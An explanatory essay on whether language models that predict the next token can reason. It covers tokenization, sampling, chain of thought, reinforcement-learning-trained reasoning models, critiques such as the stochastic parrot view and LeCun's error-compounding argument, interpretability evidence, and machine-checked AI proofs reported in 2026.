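# Whether next-token prediction can yield reasoning, and what happens to the paths not taken

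## How a language model writes out a chain of reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write an answer by predicting the next piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. They use the same process to write a poem or a mathematical proof.

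People disagree about whether a system that works like this can reason. Critics argue that it produces text that only looks like valid argument, and that it handles dead ends badly because it never returns to an option it has passed over. Much of the disagreement depends on details of how the system works, which the usual short description, "it just predicts the next word", leaves out.

### Tokens and the writing loop

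A language model writes text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several or, at the extreme, into single characters or bytes, according to the notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing. Developers fix the vocabulary of tokens beforehand, for example with byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's slides *Tokenization* (2026) describe. A program starts from single characters, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a collection of documents, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. Token boundaries therefore depend on frequency rather than logic. One step of an argument, such as "3 × 8 = 24", takes several tokens.

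Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, work through a prediction for the words "So long and thanks for". To keep it readable they pretend that the vocabulary has only four tokens. The network gives each a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

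$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the formula gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The system still has to pick one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely one, which tends to produce dull and repetitive text. Most systems instead sample a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come up in about a third of runs. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before sampling. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, while at 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely.

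Suppose the token drawn is "all". The program adds it to the text, the network predicts again from "So long and thanks for all", and so on until the token drawn is one that marks the end. This loop is called autoregressive generation. The continuation that began with "the" is now a path not taken, one that the model gave some probability but did not write. The loop never deletes or changes a token once it is in the text. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most language models still work this way. It gives the difficulty of revisiting earlier choices as one reason for interest in diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once.

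### Training is a different process from writing

The scores come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, a program runs the network over an enormous collection of text and compares its prediction at each position with the token that comes next in the text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. It is 0.82 if the next token is "all", which had a probability of 0.44, and 2.53 if it is "that", which had 0.08. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average penalty. It treats whichever token comes next in the document as correct, so a page of bad arithmetic counts as much as a page of good arithmetic.

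When the model makes a wrong prediction during training, the training program puts the document's own token into the text and moves on to the next position. This is called teacher forcing, and it means the model always predicts from a correct history. In autoregressive generation, the model predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes, which it never does during pretraining.

People use "next-token prediction" to mean both training a model to predict the next token and having it write text one token at a time. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this confuses the debate. A model that has learned to predict well may still go wrong while writing, because small errors accumulate over a long text. Or teacher forcing, which trains the model to predict each token from the correct preceding ones, may have failed to teach it the right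 prediction, in which case more careful writing cannot fix the problem.

After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on people's preferences between two responses. Reasoning models get another kind of training, described at the end of this section.

### What one position can read from another

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network that passes each token in the text through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and 96 or more in large ones. The network first turns the token into a list of numbers, and each layer then modifies the list. These lists are called hidden states, and there is one for each token at each layer. The network uses the last token's hidden state at the final layer to compute the scores for the next token.

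Information moves between columns only through attention. At each layer, a position computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" at its own position and at every earlier one. Positions with better-matching keys get more weight, and a weighted sum of what the positions hold (their "values") goes into the hidden state. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" could refer to the chicken, if the sentence continues "was too tired", or to the road, if it continues "was too wide", so the hidden state at "it" may draw on both.

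A mask stops each position from attending to later ones, because otherwise the network could look up the next token during training instead of predicting it. The mask also means that the hidden states at earlier positions don't change when a new token is added. If the sentence continues with "was too tired", the state at "it" stays the same, so the network has to work out what "it" refers to at the positions of the new words, by attending back to "it" and "chicken".

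A model therefore carries forward more than the visible words. When it writes "all", the hidden states that gave "the" its 33 per cent probability remain in place, and the model can draw on every layer of them except the topmost at later positions. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how much computation the network can do between one token and the next, so a problem that needs more steps has to be spread over several tokens.

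### Writing the steps down

That is one reason to have a model write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Users can get one by including worked examples in the prompt, or just by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step".

*Everything of Thoughts*, a paper on such methods, has a sample prompt for the game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 2, 9, 10 and 12, the chain in *Everything of Thoughts* (2023) runs:

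- 12 × 2 = 24, which leaves 9, 10 and 24
- 10 − 9 = 1, which leaves 24 and 1
- 1 × 24 = 24

Each line records the numbers still available, so at later positions the model can take them from the text instead of recomputing them. This is forward reasoning, which starts from what is given and derives each step from earlier ones.

The next puzzle uses 3, 3, 8 and 8. Most people first notice that 3 × 8 = 24, but *3 3 8 8 Puzzle* (2001), from Plus, a mathematics magazine at the University of Cambridge, warns that this only makes the puzzle look too easy, since the other 3 and 8 must also be used. In the previous puzzle, the leftover numbers could be used without changing the result, because 10 − 9 is 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Here the leftover 3 and 8 make neither 1 nor 0, so the same method fails. A full list of second steps shows that breaking up the 24 again doesn't help either.

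| Second step combines | Possible results | Number left over | Results that would reach 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 3 | 27, 21, −21, 72, 8, 1/8 | 8 | 16, 32, −16, 3, 192, 1/3 |
| 24 and 8 | 32, 16, −16, 192, 3, 1/3 | 3 | 21, 27, −21, 8, 72, 1/8 |
| 3 and 8 | 11, 5, −5, 24, 3/8, 8/3 | 24 | 0, 1, 48, 576 |

In no row do the second and fourth columns share a number, so 3 × 8 is a dead end whatever comes after it.

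The solution is 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). Written as a chain, it is 8 ÷ 3 = 8/3, then 3 − 8/3 = 1/3, then 8 ÷ (1/3) = 24. The Math Doctors' *The 24 Game and Kin*, a collection of answers to readers' questions, finds it by systematically trying every operation on every pair of numbers. The first step can give twelve different results, and only 8/3 can still lead to 24. The Math Doctors remark that one would normally set fractions aside, but that doing so is the wrong choice here. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) includes a prompt for the same game that instructs the model not to choose operations with a negative or fractional result, which would rule out the only solution to this puzzle.

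A failed attempt at the same problem goes 3 × 8 = 24, then 8 − 3 = 5, then 24 − 5 = 19. All three equations are true, and the attempt uses each number once. A checker that tested only whether each line follows from the available numbers would find no error. The mistake is the choice of the first step, which a validity test can't catch because 3 × 8 = 24 is valid. Solving a problem like this requires both valid steps and a way to choose, from the many valid steps available, one that leads to the goal.

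One way is lookahead, which means choosing a step now because of what it makes possible later. A player might start with 8 ÷ 3 after seeing that 3 − 8/3 is 1/3, and that dividing 8 by 1/3 gives 24. Bachmann and Nagarajan define a lookahead task as one in which a language model must implicitly work out a later token before it writes an earlier one. To choose 8 ÷ 3 by lookahead, the model would have to work out the last two lines of the chain before writing the first. If it does this at all, it must do so in its hidden states.

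The other way is backtracking, which means giving up a line of reasoning, returning to an earlier choice and trying another option. A player who has seen 3 × 8 fail goes back to the four original numbers and tries something else. This requires no foresight, but the player must recognise the failure and remember which options are still untried. Someone working on paper can cross out the failed line, but a language model can only add to its text. It can therefore backtrack only by writing more words, such as "that fails, so back to 3, 3, 8, 8", and the failed attempt stays in the text above. The three-line format of the sample prompt leaves no room for these extra words.

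### What reinforcement learning adds

A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such models. For one version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek used only reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on human examples of reasoning.

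For each question, the model writes 16 responses by ordinary sampling. A program then scores them by fixed rules. It gives one reward for a correct final answer, which it can check by comparison with the known solution or, for computer code, by running tests, and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. It does not look at the steps. Each response then gets an "advantage", a measure of how it did against the rest of its group:

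$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

If four of 16 attempts at the 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle succeed, and a success scores one point and a failure zero, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, within limits that keep each change small. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The model therefore has to find a solution by chance occasionally before this kind of training can make solutions more likely.

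Unlike in teacher forcing, the model now learns from text it wrote itself, including wrong turns, and the accuracy reward depends on the final answer. Three true equations that arrive at 19 earn no accuracy reward. An attempt that begins with 3 × 8, abandons it and then finds 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) earns the full reward. Because the advantage applies to the whole response, the abandoned start is credited too. The model still writes one token after another and can't delete any.

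In DeepSeek's own tests, R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during this training. Its responses grew steadily longer, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and DeepSeek reports that they came to include checks and alternative approaches that nobody had taught it to write. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. In an example DeepSeek prints, the model stops in the middle of an equation, writes that it is having an "aha moment" and starts over with the same first step as before, squaring both sides.

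## The argument that next-token prediction only imitates reasoning

A critic can accept the account of R1-Zero's "aha moment" and still deny that the model reasoned. People write "wait" when a calculation has gone wrong, so the word is likely at that point, and a system that produces likely words will produce that word. The critic can say the same of "therefore" and the line that follows it.

No single author sets out this criticism in full. Put together from several texts, it has four premises:

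1. Training rewards the likeliest continuation.
2. What is likeliest depends on which words go together, not on what follows from what.
3. Finished texts show the route that worked and leave out the attempts that failed.
4. A model cannot withdraw a token it has written, and the options it passed over leave no trace.

Conclusion A is that the model produces text that resembles an argument without having derived it. Conclusion B is that this explains why models backtrack badly and give attractive wrong answers, which are incorrect answers that the wording of a question makes more likely than the correct one.

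Conclusion A depends only on premises 1 and 2. Premises 3 and 4 mainly concern backtracking. A model that answers a trick question with a single wrong word has no earlier words to withdraw, so premise 4 can't explain that mistake.

### Likely text and valid steps

Premise 1 describes pretraining fairly well, though "likeliest" needs qualifying. The training penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so if two continuations occur equally often, the model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) also point out in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that a likely token need not begin a likely text. Suppose a model gives X a probability of 0.6 and Y 0.4, that X has two equally likely endings, and that Y has the same ending nine times in ten. The most likely complete text then begins with Y and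 has a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for either text that begins with X.

The premise fits reasoning models less well. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers, even when the text leading to them was unlikely. A critic can correctly reply that this stage only strengthens what the pretrained model already writes occasionally, but the reward is still not based on likelihood.

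The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) give the best-known statement of this premise in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where they describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. They argue that the training data contain only the forms of language, so a model has no access to what the forms mean, and that readers find the output coherent because they habitually look for a speaker's intention behind words. As evidence, they cite tests in which researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. They take the results to show that the models had relied on those clues. They were writing about BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which all predate today's reasoning models.

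Bender and Gebru are writing about meaning, however, while premise 2 is about inference, and a system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator has no access to the meaning of "3 × 8", yet it gets 24 by a procedure that works for every pair of numbers it can hold. If a network had learned such a procedure, it would still lack meaning in their sense, but premise 2 would be false of it.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply the premise to inference. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which someone who asks a model for the first person on the Moon is really asking which words most often follow "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and the model answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the most common continuation. They explain chain of thought similarly, arguing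 that "let's think step by step" makes the model write in a style associated with correct solutions in the training data, without any real deduction. On their account, a model can propose explanations but does not check them against the world.

The Moon example works because many texts repeat the fact. It is harder to extend to a question nobody has written down before. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, ask for the value of

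$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x}-\frac{1}{x}$$

at $x=\pi$. The expression simplifies to 1, so in a correct text the right continuation is "1". No common phrase supplies it, and a predictor has to do the algebra or something equivalent. GPT-4o and the Claude model of the time never got it right when they answered at once, and did much better when told to work step by step.

Premise 2 therefore conflates a claim about the text with a claim about the network. In a page of correct mathematics, the likely next line very often follows from the lines above, so a line can be both likely and a valid inference. The training penalty scores only the prediction, so it doesn't settle whether the network reached that line by inference or by some shortcut. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an opponent of LeCun's in a debate compared such training to evolution, where a rule as simple as maximising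 offspring produced complicated organisms. The comparison makes it plausible that simple training could lead to real inference, but it can't show that it has.

Højer (2025) gives the most careful version of the premise in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. He describes a model as a Markov kernel, which here means a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token after any text up to a maximum length. Training fits this rule to the data, but nothing in the training objective requires it to follow logical implication. In his view, output looks logical because the model approximately reproduces logical regularities in the data, which doesn't guarantee consistency.

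The description itself excludes very little. A theorem-proving program with finite memory also fits it, as a kernel that gives one output a probability of 1. What remains is the point about guarantees, and Højer turns that into something measurable:

$$V\big(\kappa(\cdot\mid x),\,\kappa(\cdot\mid t(x))\big)\le\epsilon \qquad\qquad \kappa(y\mid x)\ge 1-\delta$$

$\kappa(\cdot\mid x)$ stands for the model's probabilities after the text $x$. In the first condition, $t$ is a change that does not affect the logic, such as listing the puzzle's numbers as 8, 3, 8, 3, and $V$ measures how much $t$ shifts the probabilities. In the second, $y$ is a conclusion that follows from $x$ by a rule of logic, and the model should give it a probability close to 1. The smaller $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the closer the model is to behaving logically.

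The second condition suits questions with only one conclusion to draw. A perfect player of the game of 24 would fail it, because many first steps are valid and no player can give each of them a probability near 1.

Two kinds of evidence would count against premise 2: small values of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ on problems unlike anything in the training data, and signs inside the network that it computes the intermediate results. Later experiments test for both. The first kind alone would not persuade Højer, who says such measurements only show how stable the model's predictions are. On that view good performance can never amount to reasoning, and the disagreement is partly about the word "reasoning". He proposes "inference" instead, in the statistician's sense of generalising from a sample.

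At the other extreme, *On the (Intuitionistic) Logic of Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explores the idea that predicting a token extends a proof in a formal logic. Its formalism is a reason not to treat prediction and proof as opposites by definition, but it isn't evidence about what existing models have learned.

### What finished solutions leave out

The three-line solution to 3, 3, 8, 8 begins with 8 ÷ 3 and doesn't show that 3 × 8 fails. Someone who learned only from such solutions would always see the right first step but not how anyone found it. Xiang and colleagues make the fullest case for this claim, which is premise 3.

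They use a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one of a finite set of points, no three of which lie on a straight line, until it touches another point. That point becomes the new pivot and the line turns on. Can one choose the start so that every point serves as a pivot infinitely often? The solution takes a few sentences:

- Start with a line that has about half the points on each side. It keeps that division as it turns.
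- Take any other point and draw through it a line that divides the points in the same way.
- At some moment the turning line is parallel to this second line. Since both divide the points identically, they must be the same line, so the turning line passes through the chosen point.

According to Xiang and colleagues, only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved the problem. Most tried standard tools, such as drawing the outer boundary of the set, which did not work. Those who succeeded experimented with drawings first. The opening step of the solution looks pointless until one knows how the line will behave, so anyone who writes it down has already worked out the whole approach. They add that the solution appears widely online, but there is almost no discussion of why the standard tools fail.

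They write the process as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, the $z$'s are exploratory thoughts, the $s$'s are the published steps and $a$ is the answer. Training text usually contains $q$, the $s$'s and $a$. For school algebra this does little harm, because the published steps are also how one finds the answer. For hard problems it removes the part a learner most needs. The lengths of models' answers fit this account: on a set of competition problems, models other than OpenAI's o1 series wrote solutions about as long as the human ones, as if they had learned to write up a solution without first searching for it.

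Premise 3 would fail if pretraining text contained many written-out failed attempts at hard problems, for instance in forum threads or draft notes. Even if it holds, it is a fact about the training data, which developers can change. Xiang and colleagues argue that o1 already writes out the missing exploration, one token at a time like any other model. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning similarly trained the model on its own wrong turns. Premise 3 may well explain why older models rarely searched, but it gives no reason to think that next-token predictors can't search.

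### Words that stay on the page

The first half of premise 4 describes how the writing loop works, and several authors trace the failings in conclusion B to it. An economics paper on ChatGPT, *Loquacity and Visible Emotion* (2023), suggests that being "forward-only" could be the source of some of the model's most glaring limitations. In the same year, Bubeck and colleagues reported failures in arithmetic, summarising and story writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite that work as an example of the informal belief that next-token predictors plan poorly, and complain that the literature blames next-token prediction and the inability to backtrack interchangeably. Wyatt and colleagues also list the inability to revise earlier decisions in light of later ones as a limitation, but argue that the hidden states may hold longer-range plans than the output shows.

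The second half of the premise is that unchosen options leave no trace. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post that disputes LeCun's view, states this most plainly. It claims that any concepts or strategies exist only within the computation for one token and "are cleared at each step". This is too strong for transformers, because the earlier hidden states remain available. A defensible version is that models don't use whatever those states hold about unchosen options. Experiments would count against this version if they found such options in the hidden states and showed that these options affect later tokens.

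Conclusion B also includes a causal claim, which needs its own test. If models backtrack badly because they can't withdraw words, systems that can revise their text should do better on the same problems, other things being equal. If those systems fail in the same way, something else is the cause.

### "Cannot" and "tends not to"

Some critics claim that a system that learns by next-token prediction and writes one token at a time cannot reason, however large it becomes. Others make the weaker claim that such a system tends not to reason, and that different data or further training might change this.

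Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of something like the strong version. In slides for a January talk, LeCun (2024) calls autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His slides from March (2024) show a tree of all possible token sequences with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each token has some chance $e$ of leaving the smaller tree. If no path leads back, an answer of $n$ tokens has a $(1-e)^n$ chance of being correct, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer.

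LeCun repeated in September 2025 that auto-regressive LLMs are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In April 2026 he told an audience that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). According to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI?*, a summary of one of his talks, he considers chain of thought a trick and prefers systems that search for an answer that scores well against an objective.

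The formula does not fully support the conclusion in the slides. It assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and proposes testing whether an error model that allows recovery fits real systems better than $(1-e)^n$. If it does, the argument is false of those systems. Besides, the formula describes how often long answers are correct, and a careless human reasoner also makes more mistakes in a longer proof.

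In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, Bender went further and said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance" (The Student Life, *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*). Taken literally, this can't be right. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing succeeds about once in a thousand tries, and R1-Zero answered most of the questions correctly. She may mean that nothing in the system aims at truth, which is more reasonable, but high scores neither support nor refute it.

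Højer, Xiang and colleagues, and Bachmann and Nagarajan hold weaker positions. Højer says it is unknown whether language models can in principle enforce logical structure. One clear case of a model deriving a conclusion would refute the strong version of the argument, but even thousands might not refute the weak version, which is about how often models fail and on what kinds of problem.

### The reply from the chain rule

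Defenders of next-token prediction have a quick answer to the strong version. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n \mid p)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i \mid p,\,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the question and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the tokens of the response. If an expert always solves game-of-24 puzzles and writes every solution in the same format, then for 3, 3, 8, 8 the first factor gives "8" a probability of 1, the second gives "÷" a probability of 1 after "8", and so on to the end. A predictor with exactly these probabilities would write the expert's solution one token at a time and never need to delete anything.

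The reply refutes the claim that writing from left to right by itself rules out sound answers, but it establishes little else. The rule holds for every distribution, including distributions over text that involves no reasoning, so it reveals nothing specific to reasoning. It also takes the expert's probabilities as given. To assign a probability of 1 to the opening "8", a predictor must already have solved the puzzle or memorised the answer, and the formula doesn't show how it could do either.

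A real model has to compute those probabilities, and Xiang and colleagues stress that computing a single next token can be arbitrarily hard, even when only one token is correct. The model must also learn the probabilities from its training text, and if premise 3 is right, that text mostly lacks the expert's exploration.

Training may also fail to find a good predictor even when one exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on a simple path-finding task by teacher forcing, and the networks did no better than choosing a path at random. On some of the easier versions, one of the same networks learned to write the correct path when the researchers hid the earlier correct tokens from it during training, so ordinary next-token training had missed a solution that the network could learn.

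## Telling word association from inference

Checking Højer's two conditions requires access to a model's probabilities, but a simpler pair of tests requires only its answers. The first test is to reword a problem without changing its logic. If the answer changes, it rests on association. The second is to change the logic while keeping the wording nearly the same. If the answer changes in the way the new logic requires, it rests on inference.

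### One puzzle in three versions

The 3, 3, 8, 8 puzzle and a close neighbour can go through both tests.

| Numbers given | Change from the original | A correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 8, 8 | none | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) |
| eight, three, eight, three | new wording, same problem | 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) |
| 3, 3, 8, 9 | one digit, new problem | 8 × (9 − 3 − 3) |

A model that has learned the well-known solution only as a string of symbols might write it for the first version but fail on the second, which lacks the familiar string "3, 3, 8, 8". On the third, it might replace an 8 with the 9 and write 9 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), which looks right but equals 27. A model that works out the puzzle should solve the first two versions the same way and find a new solution for the third.

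The first test is too easy on its own, because a model that writes 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) for every question would pass it. The second is also too easy on its own if any change of answer counts, because a model that guesses at random would often change its answer. Models also sample their tokens, so one run is weak evidence, and researchers instead compare accuracy over many questions of each kind.

The same tests work on a school word problem. Renaming the shopper or adding that some of the apples are green should not change the answer, but replacing "more" with "fewer" should. The second test also works on riddles, using a small edit that removes the trick.

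Even a model that passes both tests may be relying on memory. There are only 715 different sets of four numbers from 1 to 10, and a large network could store a solution for each. To test for this, researchers can look inside the network for intermediate results or set problems that nobody has solved.

### Accuracy that depends on how likely the words are

The best-known evidence for association comes from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues. They argue that a network trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on problems where likelihood has no bearing on which answer is right.

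McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding means counting back 13 places for every letter, whether the hidden message is a common sentence or a strange one. But GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and only 13 per cent when it was unlikely. They also varied how common the task itself is. A shift of 13 is an old internet convention for hiding spoilers, while most other shifts are rare, and GPT-4 did better with the common one.

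GPT-4 therefore fails the first test on this task. It doesn't behave like a pure associator either, because a system that only guessed plausible sentences would almost never produce an implausible one that matched the cipher letter for letter. A short calculation shows how a network could decode and still lean towards familiar words. If $x$ is the coded text and $a$ and $b$ are two candidate messages, then

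$$\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid a)}{P(x\mid b)}\times\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

Suppose the hidden word is "stale", and the network's rough decoding favours "stale" over "state" by 4 to 1. If "state" is 20 times as common in similar contexts, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "state", and the network will usually write the wrong word. If the decoding were accurate enough to favour "stale" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 50 to 1 for the right word. On this account, a network can be sensitive to likely wording and still be making inferences, and the sensitivity reflects how unreliable those inferences are.

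Results from OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, also fit this picture. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the investigation with o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. It did much better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate on likely examples and tasks than on unlikely ones, and it used fewer thinking tokens on the likely ones. A chain of thought lets the model decode letter by letter, which strengthens the evidence from the cipher but doesn't remove the model's bias toward familiar text. o1 is now two years old, so the result is a poor guide to how strong that bias is in the models of late 2026.

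People also fail the first test. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares models with people on logic problems whose content varies while the form stays the same. Both do better when the content supports the logically correct answer. For example, the flaw in "All roses need water; this plant needs water; so this plant is a rose" is easier to see than the same flaw in an argument whose conclusion one already believes. If any sensitivity to wording ruled out inference, it would rule out inference in people too. To show that a model isn't inferring, a critic would have to find that its answers follow the wording and hardly respond to the logic.

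### The middle step between Dallas and Austin

Looking inside a network can show whether it retrieved a stored answer or worked one out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. They gave it the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

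The network could have reached "Austin" in two ways. It may have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin", since the words often occur together. Or it may have gone from Dallas to Texas, which the sentence never mentions, and then from Texas to its capital. Both produce the same word, so you can't tell from the answer which happened.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because each has many unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model, a network that imitates the original using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. They traced which features strengthened which others as the model produced its answer. The resulting diagram had paths from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin".

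The diagram describes the imitation, so they checked it by interfering with the original model:

- When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, "Texas" stayed active and the model wrote something that was not a capital.
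- When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features, which they had found with a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last intervention is the strictest form of the second test. It changed only the middle step and left the wording, including "Dallas", as it was. The answer changed to the one that follows from the new middle step, which a direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain.

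Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct shortcut alongside the two-step route, and both make "Austin" more likely. Association and inference can therefore contribute to the same word, so it can be a mistake to ask which one produced it. This may also be why behavioural tests so often give mixed results. The model looks reliable when the shortcut and the inference agree, but when a change in the question makes them favour different answers, the result depends on which is stronger.

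The experiment refutes premise 2 as a claim about every answer a model gives, but it can't show how often models work like this. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples, including one on how the model plans rhymes, as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and they warn that the selection is biased. The second step was also not perfectly general. When they put in the features of a place that was not an American state, they sometimes had to strengthen those features a lot before the answer changed, whereas a clean rule of the form "find the capital of X" would work the same way for any kind of place.

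### Checked proofs of open problems

A mathematical proof is much harder than two steps of inference about well-known cities. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

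If nobody has solved a problem, a model can't have memorised the solution. Such a problem avoids the weakness of the 24 puzzle, provided it really was unsolved and nobody gave the model the main ideas. The second condition is disputed for an earlier result. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas for the solution it announced in September. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

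Many of the October manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. A small program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls it "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless". Merely sounding like a proof doesn't affect the result, so the kernel is almost ideal for the second test. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent.

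The rest show why such a judge matters. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 more. The error broke the argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. A wrong sign can destroy an argument while barely changing how the page looks, and this is the kind of text that conclusion A predicts. But human mathematicians also make sign errors, so three cases among 722 don't favour either side much.

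Nobody yet knows the error rate in the unchecked part. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts near his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In late November, the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most prominent results in the release, was still awaiting verification, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times.

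Lean checks that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but a person must also confirm that the statement is the one mathematicians care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had done this for most of the October results. The risk of a mismatch is small for the best-known result, that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

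Stronger confirmation came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Under the hypothesis, all the zeros in question have real part exactly 1/2, so if it is true, OpenAI's claim about the zeta function is also true. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check on University of Waterloo servers, in which a second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

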